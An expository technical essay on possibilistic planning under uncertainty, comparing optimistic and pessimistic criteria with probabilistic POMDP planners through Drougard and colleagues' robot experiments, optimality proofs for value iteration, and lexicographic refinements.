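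In the simulations, the robot's vision was worse than either planner assumed. Whenever the robot was more than four squares from both targets, the software mislabelled each target with a fixed probability in each experiment. Drougard and colleagues tried several values for this probability, mostly above one half. At closer range, APPL's probabilities were exactly right. They recorded the average reward over 10,000 simulations. Since the robot learns the truth on reaching a target, it never ends up choosing B under either planner, so a run that takes k steps to reach A earns 100 − k.

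Poor vision reduced the probabilistic robot's reward more than the possibilistic robot's. Drougard and colleagues also fixed the misreading probability at 0.8 and started both robots with beliefs of varying strength in the wrong arrangement. The possibilistic robot again earned more reward. They concluded that possibilistic policies can outperform probabilistic ones when the observation function is imprecise, contrary to the common view in robotics that Bayesian methods are the natural choice for gathering information.

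In the 2015 version of the study, Drougard and colleagues add that the probabilistic policy does better when the misreading probability is 0.6 or less. This holds even at 0.6, where distant vision is worse than a coin toss and APPL treats it as right about 70 per cent of the time at the start. The possibilistic planner therefore has an advantage only when distant vision is wrong more than 60 per cent of the time, an error rate most designers would notice.

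### Why only one of the robots goes back and forth

The probabilistic robot multiplies its odds by the strength of each reading, as the agent at the doors did. In APPL's model, a pair of labels, one A and one B, is at the start evidence of about 5.6 to 1 for the arrangement they indicate. If each label is misread with probability 0.8, independently of the other, both are wrong 64 per cent of the time and both are right 4 per cent. Otherwise the robot sees two As or two Bs, which favour neither arrangement while it is equally far from both targets. The robot soon becomes confident in the wrong arrangement and sets off for B.

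Within four squares of B, the robot begins to receive good readings. These gradually correct its mistake, and it may turn round before reaching B. But the way to A leads back through the region where its readings are bad. As these accumulate, it makes the same mistake again and heads back towards B. Drougard and colleagues found that the robot loses a lot of time in this loop.

They also found that the robot's average reward rises again when misreading becomes very likely. The robot is then so confident that it walks all the way to B, where it learns the truth for certain. No later reading can mislead it, so it goes directly to A. With a somewhat better camera, it has just enough doubt to turn back too early.

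The possibilistic robot may also set off towards B. Suppose it corrects itself two squares from B and still has a doubt of 0.16. On its way to A, it ignores every reading taken more than four squares from A, because these readings have error degrees above 0.31. It can revise its conclusion only when it gets as close to A as it was to B.

The same rule can make the robot throw away good evidence. If it is one square from A and the software mislabels that target, which happens about 5 per cent of the time, it turns away and crosses almost the whole grid. No reading can correct the mistake until the robot is next to B, even if the distant vision works well. This probably explains much of the robot's disadvantage at lower misreading rates, since a Bayesian robot would keep combining the readings.

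In the target task, APPL's trouble at misreading rates above 0.6 is more likely to come from its wrong observation model than from its approximations, though these could in principle explain part of the result. APPL does better at rates up to 0.6 with the same policy and the same approximations. In *Structured Possibilistic Planning Using Decision Diagrams* (2014), Drougard, Teichteil-Königsbuch and colleagues compare a faster version of their planner with APPL on a task in which a rover inspects and samples rocks. Given the same computing time, APPL earned less even though it had the correct probabilities, which they attribute to its approximations.

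The comparison also puts probabilistic planning at a disadvantage because APPL had a single precise estimate of the camera's long-range accuracy, and that estimate was wrong. A designer who distrusted the camera beyond four squares could have set its accuracy there to one half, and the robot would then have given those readings no weight. Planners that work with sets of probabilities offer a more general solution. Drougard and colleagues intended to compare their method with such planners, which they regarded as extremely difficult to run in practice. Their experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a rough ranking of readings can be safer than precise numbers that are badly wrong.

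### How much the optimism mattered

Drougard and colleagues attribute the result to the belief update and don't mention optimism when explaining the loop. They did not test a pessimistic planner, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the belief update from that of optimism. It is still possible to work out what a pessimistic planner would have done.

The pessimistic value of every belief in this task is also 1. The robot learns which target it has reached when it gets there, and if it has found B, it can still walk to A, so the worst outcome is a detour. The two criteria therefore give the same values and differ only in the routes they lead to.

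The optimistic robot heads for the target it currently believes to be A, because it is fully possible that it will find A there. A pessimistic robot needs a guarantee, and it can get a complete one only by visiting a target. From any square, the quickest plan that is certain to succeed is to visit the nearer target and then, if necessary, cross to the other. If the algorithm keeps the action that last raised a belief's value, as in the wall-sensing room, the pessimistic robot would follow this plan and ignore its camera until it reached a target.

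From the start, this takes either 9 moves or 9 + 18 = 27, for a reward of 91 or 73. The average is 82 if each target is equally likely to be A. Drougard and colleagues plot average rewards between 62 and 76 for their two planners in the test with a wrong initial belief and a misreading probability of 0.8. By this calculation, which is not from their study, a robot that ignored its camera would have done better than either planner.

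With good vision, the order would change, since a robot that follows reliable readings reaches A in about nine moves nearly every time. Optimism made the possibilistic robot act on its current best guess, but the probabilistic robot also acted on its best guess. The difference between them came from how each revised its guess. This fits Drougard and colleagues' explanation, and it means their experiment gives little support to optimism itself.

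Drougard and colleagues have themselves used this kind of belief without optimism. Drougard, Dubois and colleagues (2015), in *Planning in Partially Observable Domains with Fuzzy Epistemic States and Probabilistic Dynamics*, keep the possibilistic belief update, which they say lets an agent change its mind "radically and rapidly", but use probabilities to predict the next reading. To get them, they convert the possibility degrees into probabilities, with total ignorance becoming an even distribution. They then value each belief pessimistically, by a weighted sum of the worst rewards at successive levels of plausibility. For a robot that would gain 100 by choosing A and lose 100 by choosing B, and whose doubt is x, choosing the target it favours is worth

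(1 − x) · 100 + x · (−100) = 100 − 200x.

This value is about −41 at the start, after one reading that favours a target, and about 84 one square away, after a reading that still favours that target. Under total ignorance, it is −100, the worst reward. This planner can use measured probabilities and ordinary rewards, and doesn't need a common scale for plausibility and satisfaction.

### When the robot cannot leave the wrong target

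Sabbadin preferred the pessimistic criterion in 1999, but a year later, after comparing possibilistic and probabilistic algorithms, advised using the optimistic criterion for problems where the agent cannot get stuck in an unsatisfactory state. Drougard and colleagues followed this advice. Their task meets the condition because the robot recognises B when it arrives and can act on that knowledge by leaving.

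The following variation is an illustration, not one of the paper's test cases. Suppose B stands on a trapdoor, so a robot that enters B's square can never leave. Suppose also that the camera no longer works automatically, so the robot has to stop to take a reading. It took one at the start, and the labels indicate that target 1 is A. The robot can now walk to target 1 without taking another reading, or it can stop on the last square before the target, take another reading and then choose.

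The error degree of the reading at the start is 9/(9√2) ≈ 0.71. If the robot commits to a target on this reading alone, the trap is possible to that degree, so the pessimistic value is max(1 − 0.71, 0) ≈ 0.29. One square from the target, the error degree is only 1/(9√2) ≈ 0.08. If a second reading there confirms the first, the robot enters the target. If it contradicts the first, the robot walks to the other target. In either case the pessimistic value is about 0.92. The second reading takes only one extra step, because the square next to target 1 is on the way, and the robot has a long walk only if that reading sends it to the other corner.

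As with the hole in the wall-sensing room, the optimistic rule gives both plans a value of 1, so the robot has no reason to look first. If the planner breaks ties in favour of shorter plans, the robot won't look.

In Drougard and colleagues' hybrid, the pessimistic half applies to what the robot believes at the end of the plan, so the value depends on whether the robot finds out where it is when it arrives.

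| Rule | Commit at the start | Look from the next square |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Hybrid, if the robot recognises the target on arrival | 1 | 1 |
| Hybrid, if it does not | 0.29 | 0.92 |
| Fully optimistic | 1 | 1 |

If the robot recognises the target on arrival, the hybrid assumes that it will recognise A, which leaves no doubt and gives the plan a value of 1. If the robot learns nothing on arrival, its doubt of 0.71 remains, and the hybrid is as cautious as the pessimistic rule. But the trap is equally harmful in both cases, so a robot that will notice it has fallen in should be no more willing to take the risk than one that won't.

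The optimistic robot would be safer if the camera took a reading after every move, as it does in the original task. The readings would become more reliable as the robot approached a target, and it would normally turn away if the last one showed B. But it would be protected only because its route happened to pass a good place to look. An optimistic planner would still have no reason to make a detour, or accept some other penalty, to get a good reading.

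Drougard and colleagues tested their optimistic planner on one task with permanent losses, though without hidden states. A robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and on any move it may vanish with a probability that depends on its location. They translated these probabilities into possibility degrees in two ways. In the first model, the more probable outcome of each move had degree 1, and the other outcome had a degree equal to its probability. In the second, vanishing always had degree 1, and surviving had a degree equal to its probability.

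The first model led to shorter successful runs, but the robot's behaviour was described as dangerous. With the second model, the robot reached the goal more often, and about as often as with an exact probabilistic planner on the problems that planner could solve. This is because, in the first model, survival has degree 1 for a move that the robot survives 60 per cent of the time, the same as for a perfectly safe move. In the second, it has degree 0.6. Since the optimistic rule treats a route as only as possible as its least possible step, the planner then picks the route whose most dangerous move is the least dangerous.

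So a designer can make an optimistic planner more careful by lowering the plausibility of success. But the planner still doesn't count how many risky moves a route has, as with the slips in the wall-sensing room. If the robot has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each move, it would survive a ten-move route only about 11 per cent of the time, but the planner gives that route the same value as a one-move route.

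## Why optimality was proved for the optimistic planner and not the pessimistic one

A designer who expects hidden hazards would prefer a pessimistic planner. Drougard and colleagues wanted one for "unsafe problems", but in 2013 they could prove only that their optimistic algorithm returns an optimal policy. Value iteration assigns each state a value and an action, and the actions can form a useless policy even when all the values are correct.

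### Correct values, useless actions

Drougard and colleagues show this with two states. State 1 has preference 0 and state 2 has preference 1. In state 1 the robot can stay or move, and moving is certain to take it to state 2. In state 2 both actions keep it there.

The values of states 1 and 2 start at 0 and 1. After one round both are 1, which is correct, because the robot can reach state 2 in one move. For each state, earlier algorithms then accepted any action with the highest score under these final values. In state 1, moving and staying both score 1, because both lead to a state now worth 1. The algorithm may return "stay", which would keep the robot in state 1 forever, with preference 0.

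Nothing in this example is uncertain, so the optimistic and pessimistic equations agree, and both have the fault. Sabbadin wrote in 1999 that the planner can obtain the best strategy from the actions' final scores. Here the scores are equal, so they don't identify the best strategy.

The fault disappears if the robot has a deadline and its policy may depend on the time left. With two or more steps left, staying and moving are equally good because the robot can still move later. With one step left, only moving is good, so the policy can delay the move only until the last step. A stationary policy has no last step, so if it delays the move once, it does so every time.

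Ordinary planners avoid the fault by discounting, which multiplies a reward by a fixed fraction for each step of delay. Suppose the fraction is 0.9 and the robot earns 1 for every step it spends in state 2. State 2 is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and state 1 is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9 if the robot moves at once. Waiting a step first is worth only 8.1, so the final values show which action is better.

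The same difference appears in the equation for the policy "always stay". With discounting, the value u of state 1 under this policy must satisfy u = 0.9u, so u = 0. In the possibilistic model it must satisfy u = u, which is true of every level on the scale. The correct level is 0, but the planner has already assigned state 1 a level of 1 from a different policy, and the equation does not rule that out. Drougard and colleagues note that the possibilistic equation uses only minimum and maximum, so it has no product in which to include a discount factor. They add that probabilistic planners without discounting have the same problem.

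### The repair of 2013

They fix this by recording an action when it proves useful. Every state starts with its own preference as its value and "stay" as its action. In each round the algorithm computes the new values as before, but it replaces a state's action only if the state's value has strictly risen. In the two-state example, state 1's value rises in the first round, when moving is the only action that scores 1, so the algorithm records "move". In the second round staying also scores 1, but the value doesn't rise, so "move" remains. The same rule produced the policy for the wall-sensing room.

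Drougard and colleagues prove that if every state has a stay action, this algorithm finds the highest optimistic value for every state and a stationary policy that achieves it. Under the optimistic criterion, a policy's value is that of its best run, and a run's value is the smaller of its possibility and the preference of its last state. In the 2014 version, they define the infinite-horizon value as the highest such value over runs of every length. They also state that the policy is best among all policies, including those that use the whole history.

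As in Sabbadin's algorithm, values never fall from one round to the next, because the robot can always spend the extra step staying where it is. The algorithm stops when a round changes nothing. Every other round raises the value of at least one state by at least one level, so the number of rounds is at most the number of states times the number of levels. For a robot that always knew its square in Sabbadin's room, the limit would be 7 × 5 = 35 rounds, although four were enough.

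Few states keep "stay" as their action. A state keeps it only if its value never rises above its own preference, either because the robot cannot plausibly reach a better state or because the state is hopeless, like the bottom of a hole. The value of such a state therefore remains equal to its preference throughout. The 2013 paper mistakenly gives this value as 0, although Sabbadin's goal square keeps "stay" and has value 1. Drougard and colleagues corrected the error in 2015.

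Most of the proof concerns the policy. It must show that, from any starting state s₀ with final value u\*(s₀), the stationary policy has a run whose possibility and final preference are both at least u\*(s₀). The proof starts with a policy that may depend on time, because the theory already gives a best one for a fixed number of steps. Among the runs that achieve u\*(s₀) under such policies, it takes a shortest.

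No state on that run has a final value below u\*(s₀). As long as the final value stays equal to u\*(s₀), the stationary policy prescribes the same actions as the time-dependent one. If the run reaches a state with a higher final value, the two policies may prescribe different actions, so the proof discards the rest of the run and starts again with a shortest run from that state. Each restart state has a higher final value than every state before it, so the combined run never visits the same state twice and ends within as many steps as there are states.

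### One good run is not enough

An optimistic value of v needs a single run as evidence. A pessimistic value of v is a claim about all of them. The pessimistic value of a policy is

min over all runs of max(1 − possibility of the run, preference of its last state),

so for this to be at least v, every run whose possibility exceeds 1 − v has to end in a state with preference at least v.

In the version of the wall-sensing room with a hole, the run from E to the goal is enough to show that moving down has optimistic value 1, but it doesn't show whether moving down could also lead to the hole. The runs keep branching with more steps, and a proof for the pessimistic planner has to cover every branch that is plausible enough.

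Drougard and colleagues wrote in 2013 that a pessimistic version of the algorithm is easy to construct but that its optimality "seems hard to prove", essentially because constructing a maximising trajectory doesn't suffice. They still described the proof as difficult in the longer French version of 2015. Both times they named two works that might help: an article by Paul Weng on the general conditions under which dynamic programming is valid for possibilistic decisions, and the book *Sequential decision-making problems* (2010), in which Pralet, Schiex and Verfaillie set out a common algebra for many kinds of decision problem.

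*An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (Pralet, Verfaillie and Schiex, 2007), an earlier article by the same three researchers, suggests how that algebra would treat the two planners. It describes a decision problem as a set of variables that the solver eliminates one after another, each with its own operator. The question "is there a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes this formula true?" becomes a maximum over x, a minimum over y and a maximum over z. The optimistic planner uses a maximum for both actions and outcomes, while the pessimistic planner alternates between a maximum for its own action and a minimum for what follows. The article's models have finitely many variables, though, so they describe a fixed number of steps, for which the pessimistic planner's optimality was never in doubt.

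Sabbadin's 1999 paper already relies on a result from the year before, that working backwards from a deadline gives a best pessimistic policy. The reason is that a run is as possible as its least possible step, so "1 minus the possibility of the run" equals the largest value of "1 minus the possibility of a step". The worst case over whole runs therefore breaks up into one-step worst cases:

value from s₀ = min over s₁ of max(1 − π(s₁ | s₀, a), value of the rest of the policy from s₁).

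Therefore, no p-step policy, however complicated, can guarantee more than value iteration gives after p rounds. It was uncertain whether a single stationary policy reaches the limit of these values when the number of steps is unbounded.

### Ranking states by value and by round

It does when there is a stay action. The following derivation is not in Drougard and colleagues' papers, but its main idea is standard in the theory of games on graphs. The algorithm is theirs with the pessimistic equation in place of the optimistic one, and it changes an action only when the value strictly rises.

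Each state s has a final value u\*(s) and a round r(s) in which it first reached that value. If it had that value from the start, r(s) is 0.

Now take a state s with r(s) = i, where i is at least 1. The algorithm chose its action a in round i, using the values from round i − 1, and the action scored u\*(s). Because the score is a minimum over all successors, every successor s′ passes at least one of two tests:

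- 1 − π(s′ | s, a) ≥ u\*(s), so the move to s′ is too implausible to lower the guarantee
- uᵢ₋₁(s′) ≥ u\*(s), so s′ was already worth at least u\*(s) one round earlier.

A plausible move is one that fails the first test. It must pass the second test, so, because values never fall, the final value of s′ is at least u\*(s). If the two final values are equal, s′ had reached its final value by round i − 1, so r(s′) is smaller than r(s). Every plausible move therefore either raises the value, or leaves it the same and lowers the round number.

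A small example has both kinds of move. A robot stands on a bank and can jump to a ledge. The jump succeeds with possibility 1, but with possibility 0.5 the robot falls into a ditch, which has no way out. From the ledge, the robot can walk along a path to the goal without risk. The robot can also stay where it is at any location.

| State | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Final value | Round reached | Action |
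|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | jump |
| Ledge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | go to the path |
| Path | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | go to the goal |
| Goal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | stay |
| Ditch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stay |

When the robot jumps to the ledge, the round number goes up from 1 to 2, but the value rises from 0.5 to 1. From the ledge on, the value stays at 1 while the round number falls to 1 and then 0. The fall into the ditch is not a plausible move in this sense, because 1 − 0.5 is no lower than the bank's value of 0.5.

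A jump like this is also where the 2013 proof has to start a new run. The bank got its value of 0.5 in round 1 on the assumption that the policy would stop on the ledge. The final policy doesn't stop there, because the algorithm has since found something better. This slightly qualifies Sabbadin's remark that the computed policies guarantee a shortest path to a goal state. The round number is the shortest time in which a state's guarantee can be met, but where the value rises along the way, the policy continues for longer to end somewhere better.

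Suppose the robot starts in s₀, with v = u\*(s₀) > 0, and follows a run with possibility above 1 − v. Each step is at least as possible as the whole run, so its possibility is also above 1 − v. The first step is therefore a plausible move, and it leads to a state worth at least v. The same reasoning applies to each later step. Each move improves the rank, so the robot never returns to a state it has left. With |S| states, it must reach one with round number 0 after at most |S| − 1 moves. Under the policy it stays there, and that state's own preference equals its final value, which is at least v.

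So if the robot has at least |S| − 1 steps, every run with possibility above 1 − v ends in a state with preference at least v. The policy's pessimistic value from s₀ is therefore at least v, and by the result for fixed numbers of steps, no other policy can guarantee more. Since the policy doesn't depend on where the robot started, the same policy is best from every state.

The ranking also gives a shorter proof for the optimistic planner. At round i, the planner's chosen action has *some* successor that is possible to degree at least u\*(s) and already had at least that value a round earlier. Following such successors gives the one good run that the 2013 proof constructs. For the pessimistic planner, the same statement holds for *every* successor that matters. The difficulty that Drougard and colleagues described arises in a proof that assembles complete runs, but not in one that handles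 each move separately.

The argument is familiar from game theory. Suppose that, for some level v above 0, every move with possibility 1 − v or less is deleted. Nature chooses freely among the remaining successors, and the robot wins if it reaches a state with preference at least v. This is a *reachability game*, and planning researchers call a policy that wins it a *strong plan*. Such games are usually solved by working backwards from the winning states. The set starts with the states whose preference is at least v, and each round adds the states from which some action leads only to states already in the set. A state joins the set in the same round that pessimistic value iteration first raises its value to v or more. Every round that enlarges the set adds at least one state, so the values stop changing within |S| − 1 rounds, however many levels the scale has.

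The policy is best under the pessimistic criterion, but this criterion is coarse and can give different policies the same value. Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues have since extended value iteration without a deadline to a finer comparison that can distinguish between such policies.

### From states to beliefs

The ranking argument uses only the facts that there are finitely many states and that the stay action leaves each one unchanged. There are also finitely many possibilistic beliefs, but staying may change a belief if the robot's sensors keep working while it stands still. Drougard and colleagues rule this out by adding an observation, "nothing", which the robot always receives when it stays. In the 2014 version, any reading after staying is fully possible in every state, so it carries no information. Under either assumption, the argument applies to beliefs without changes.

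The wall-sensing room illustrates the ranks. The belief that the robot could be anywhere has value 0.8 and round number 4. If the robot moves down without slipping, its next observation leaves it believing "C or F" (0.8, round 3), certain of E (0.8, round 1) or certain of G (value 1). From "C or F" it moves right and reaches D (0.8, round 2) or G. From D it moves to F (0.8, round 1), and then to G. Slips have possibility 0.2, and 1 − 0.2 is no lower than 0.8, so they can be ignored.

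Sabbadin's robot nevertheless breaks the assumption, because it sees the walls around it even when it stays. If it could be anywhere and does nothing for one step, it may learn that it is in E. Could a reading like this lower a value? It cannot, as a short calculation shows. Let β be the belief before the reading, β(o) the possibility of reading o, and βₒ the belief after it. The conditioning rule makes the smaller of β(o) and βₒ(s) equal to the joint degree of s and o. So the worst case after a reading is

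min over o of max(1 − β(o), μ(βₒ)) = min over s and o of max(1 − joint degree of s and o, μ(s)).

For each state, some reading is fully possible, and with that reading the joint degree is β(s). The right-hand side therefore equals μ(β), the pessimistic value of the belief before the reading, so taking a reading and then stopping is worth exactly as much as stopping without one. The first round cannot lower any value, and neither can any later round, because raising the equation's inputs never lowers its outputs.

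Under the policy, a robot may be resting in a belief that satisfies its guarantee when a late reading gives it more information. It could then set off towards something better and be in an unsatisfactory state when someone checks on it. Since the reading could come at any time, no number of steps is certain to be enough. The "nothing" observation prevents this, as does a rule that ends the run the first time the policy has the robot stay.

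### When the agent cannot stand still

Many dangerous tasks have no stay action. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and an illness goes on while the doctor waits. Without a stay action, value iteration may never converge. Suppose a shuttle cannot stop and runs back and forth between a safe station, with preference 1, and a dangerous one, with preference 0. The two stations swap values in each iteration. Since the pessimistic equation values only the last state of the run, each station's value depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. The optimistic equation has the same problem.

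The theorem assumes a stay action in every state, but the argument needs one only in states with preference above 0. If a state's preference is 0, its value cannot fall below where it started, even without a stay action. The abstract of the 2013 paper mentions a stay action only "in some goal states". If an aircraft's only goal is to be on the runway, both proofs apply even though it cannot stop in the air, because it can stay on the runway once it has landed. To make the aircraft avoid a storm on the way, a modeller can treat the storm as a state with preference 0 and no exit, whatever would really happen to the aircraft inside it.

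Other tasks have no end at all, such as keeping a patient stable or a reactor within its limits. There the robot has to avoid bad states at every step, and the right criterion is the one with which Sabbadin began, which values a run by its worst state. In terms of states, its equation is

u(s) = min( μ(s), max over a of min over s′ of max(1 − π(s′ | s, a), u(s′)) ).

Here the values start at μ and can only fall, so they converge without a stay action. Choosing the policy from the final values is also safe here. If a state has final value v, its own preference is at least v, and under the best action every move with possibility above 1 − v leads to another state with value at least v. The same holds at each later step, so no run with possibility above 1 − v ever reaches a state with preference below v. Delay did harm in the two-state example because the robot had to reach a goal, whereas here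 the agent only has to avoid bad states.

This criterion correctly gives the shuttle's safe station value 0 after one round, because nothing can keep the shuttle there. In dangerous settings, the value is often 0 everywhere. The proof still holds in that case, but a guarantee of 0 doesn't rule anything out.

### The number of beliefs

The planner can be slow even with a proof of optimality. The limit on the number of rounds applies to beliefs as well as states, and beliefs are far more numerous. With 20 free squares and five levels, a planner that evaluated a million beliefs a second would need about three years for a single round. No algorithm avoids this exponential growth in the worst case, because with only the levels 0 and 1 the pessimist's problem is a reachability game with a partly hidden state, and theorists have shown that solving such games takes exponential time in general.

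Some problems have enough structure to keep the number of possible beliefs small, as Drougard and colleagues showed in 2014 with a rover that samples rocks. If the rocks start out independent and don't influence one another, and each sensor reading concerns only one rock, the belief about all the rocks is the minimum of the separate beliefs about each. With three rocks and five possibility levels, a joint belief has 5⁸ − 4⁸ = 325,089 possible values. A belief about one rock has 5² − 4² = 9, so three separate beliefs have 9³ = 729 combinations. The decomposition is exact, and a pessimistic planner could use it too, because it concerns how the rover updates its belief, not how it values that belief.

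The algorithm stores values in decision diagrams, which merge cases that share a value. Taking a minimum or maximum never creates a new value, so these diagrams tend to stay small. A probabilistic planner adds and multiplies, so it may end up with a different value for every state.

### Intervals and discounts

Planners that replace possibility degrees with intervals of probability have an easier time with pessimism, as long as they see the state and discount the future. Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *A Contracting Dynamical System Perspective toward Interval Markov Decision Processes*, study a model in which each transition probability, and each reward, is known only to lie in an interval. The pessimistic update takes the lowest reward and the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

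new value of s = max over a of [ lowest reward + γ · min over p of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and p ranges over the probability distributions that lie within the intervals. The optimistic update uses the highest reward and a maximum over p.

Jafarpour and Coogan prove that both updates are *contractions* with rate γ: if two sets of estimates differ by at most d in any state, they differ by at most γd after one update. For the pessimistic update, let p be the worst distribution for the first set of estimates. The average of the second set over p is at most d higher than that of the first, and the worst case for the second set is no higher than its average over p. The same argument works with the two sets exchanged, so their worst cases differ by at most d, and the discount reduces this to γd. Essentially the same proof works for the optimistic update, with a maximum in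 place of the minimum.

Contraction provides everything that was missing in the two-state example. The updates converge to the same values from any starting point. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 rounds. Jafarpour and Coogan show that the update for each fixed policy is also a contraction, so the equation for that policy has only one solution, and any policy that scores best under the final values achieves them. The planner therefore doesn't need a stay action or a record of when a value last rose.

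The pessimist in this model also behaves more sensibly when it can try again. Suppose a robot next to its goal succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 on each attempt and otherwise stays where it is. The goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.9. The pessimist assumes a probability of 0.6, so the value u of trying satisfies u = 0.9 · (0.6 · 10 + 0.4u), which gives about 8.4. The optimist assumes 0.9 and gets about 8.9. Both keep trying, because each step of waiting multiplies the value by 0.9. The possibilistic pessimist gave up one square from the goal when a slip had possibility 0.6, even though its policy was optimal under its own criterion. A proof that a planner maximises its criterion doesn't show that the criterion suits the task.

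### Hidden states with probabilities

Contraction relies on the discount. Without a discount, and with the state hidden, the probabilistic problem becomes harder than anything a possibilistic planner faces. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that it is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy reaches the goal with a probability above the threshold. In general, no algorithm can approximate the answer either. The result holds even when the designer knows every probability exactly. An exactly known probability is an interval of zero width, so the problem is at least as hard for planners that use intervals.

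The probabilistic agent at the two doors kept an unlimited count of readings, which hints at why. A probabilistic belief can store an unlimited amount of information about the past, so the planner can never finish listing the beliefs it may face. In a possibilistic POMDP on a finite scale, there are only finitely many beliefs, and value iteration with a stay action finds an optimal policy in finite time for both the optimistic and the pessimistic planner.

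A deadline or a discount makes the probabilistic problem manageable again. With a fixed number of steps, there are only finitely many policies to compare. With a discount, rewards far in the future add little to the total, so a planner can estimate the value to any desired accuracy by looking only finitely many steps ahead. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01. But a discount also reduces the weight given to the harm from a trap that the agent enters late. With the same γ, a loss of 100 after 66 steps counts for about 0.1 today, even though the trap is just as hard to escape.

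## A business decision that neither rule can settle

If a planner's criterion gives two plans the same value, the planner can return one as optimal even when it is clearly worse than the other. Ben Amor and colleagues illustrate this with the founder of a start-up who is rich but unknown, a state with preference 0.5. The founder can save or advertise. Saving keeps the founder rich and unknown with possibility 1, but may lead to being poor and unknown (preference 0.3) with possibility 0.2. Advertising is certain to make the founder rich and famous (preference 0.7). A famous founder can only save, and may then stay famous or be forgotten, each with possibility 1. A poor founder can also only save, and stays poor.

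There are five possible paths over two steps. A path is as possible as its least possible step and, in this model, as good as its worst state, counting the first state.

| First choice | Path from "rich and unknown" | Possibility | Worst preference | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save | poor, poor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Save | unchanged, poor | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
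| Save | unchanged, unchanged | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advertise | famous, famous | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advertise | famous, forgotten | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The optimistic value of a policy is the highest score among its paths, and the pessimistic value is the lowest. Both values are 0.5 for both policies, so any weighted average of the two values is also 0.5. Yet saving might leave the founder below 0.5, which advertising never does.

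Ben Amor and colleagues call this the *drowning effect*. Each criterion takes its value from a single path, so no other difference affects the score. The optimist's score comes from the good path on which nothing changes, so the two paths that lead to poverty don't affect it. For the pessimist, the low possibility of poverty raises the value of those two paths to 0.8, too high to affect the minimum. Both scores would be the same if the founder risked bankruptcy, with preference 0, instead of mere poverty. The pessimist's score would change only if the possibility of bankruptcy rose above 0.5, and the optimist's would not change even if it rose to 1.

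The tie is partly due to counting the first state, which caps every path at 0.5. If only the final state counted, advertising would have optimistic value 0.7 and the optimist would choose it. The pessimist would still be undecided, because under either policy the founder may, with possibility 1, end up rich and unknown.

### When every plan may fail

A tie between two tolerable plans does little harm, but poor sensors can produce ties between a reckless plan and a careful one. Suppose the agent at the two doors can no longer retreat, and its designer knows only that the sensor's accuracy is between 0.5 and 0.9. A reckless agent enters a door at once, which is worth −45 on average. A careful agent takes nine readings and enters the door that most of them favour. If the accuracy is 0.9, the careful agent is right 99.9 per cent of the time and its plan is worth 9.9. If the accuracy is 0.5, the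 readings are uninformative and its plan is also worth −45. The two plans therefore have the same worst case, and under the pessimistic rule the agent has no reason to take readings before entering.

If each reading costs even 0.01, the careful plan's worst case falls to −45.09, and the pessimistic rule then recommends the reckless plan.

A defender of pessimism can answer that the uncertainty set is at fault. If the designer can rule out accuracies below 0.6, the careful plan's worst case rises to about −19 and the pessimist takes the readings. This is a fair reply if there is evidence for that limit. Otherwise, the designer has to choose between a set that reflects what is known but gives no guidance and a narrower one that has no support. The possibilistic pessimist is in the same position when a wrong reading is fully plausible, because the pit is then fully plausible behind either door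 and every plan has value 0.

### Comparing the next path when the first ones tie

A *lexicographic refinement* ranks plans much as a dictionary orders words, moving to the next point of comparison whenever there is a tie. The pessimistic version compares the worst paths of two plans, then the next worst if those tie, and so on. The optimistic version starts with the best paths. Hélène Fargier and Régis Sabbadin proposed such refinements for single decisions in 2005.

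In *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2016) identified a further difficulty with sequences of decisions. Planners usually summarise a plan by the possibility of each final outcome, which already hides differences between plans. Suppose an event with possibility 0.4 has to happen first, and a good outcome then follows with possibility 1 under one plan and 0.5 under another. The outcome has possibility 0.4 under both plans, because a path's possibility is the minimum over its steps. The refinement therefore has to compare whole paths, step by step.

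The optimistic version writes each path as a list of all its preferences and possibilities, sorted from lowest to highest. These are the best paths in the start-up example:

- advertise: 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 1, 1
- save: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1

The first entries are the plain optimistic values, which tie. The second entries differ, and the prospect of fame leads the founder to advertise. The comparison stops there, so the paths to poverty don't affect the choice.

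The pessimistic version replaces each possibility π with 1 − π and sorts each list from highest to lowest. The worst paths then have the values 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 for advertising and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 for saving, so the pessimist also advertises, again because of fame.

However, the pessimistic version in the 2018 paper is flawed because it puts the highest entry first for preferences as well as for 1 − π. This order makes sense for 1 − π, since a single implausible step makes the whole path implausible, but a path is supposed to be only as good as its worst state. Suppose one plan is certain to give preferences of 0.5, 1 and 0 in turn, and another is certain to give 0.5 throughout. Their plain pessimistic values are 0 and 0.5, so the second plan is better. The refined comparison starts with the highest entries, 1 and 0.5, and so ranks the first plan higher even though it ends in a state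 with preference 0. The refinement should only break ties in the plain criterion, but here it reverses the ranking.

*Lexicographic refinements in possibilistic decision trees and finite-horizon Markov decision processes* (Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by counting only the final preference, but its definition reverses the choice for the start-up. The worst paths for advertising and saving tie at 0.5, 0, 0. The next worst is 0.7, 0, 0 for advertising (lasting fame) and 0.8, 0.3, 0 for saving (poverty), so the pessimist saves. The definition therefore ranks an implausible path to poverty above a fully plausible path to fame. This follows directly from the pessimistic formula, but hardly anyone would want it from a cautious adviser.

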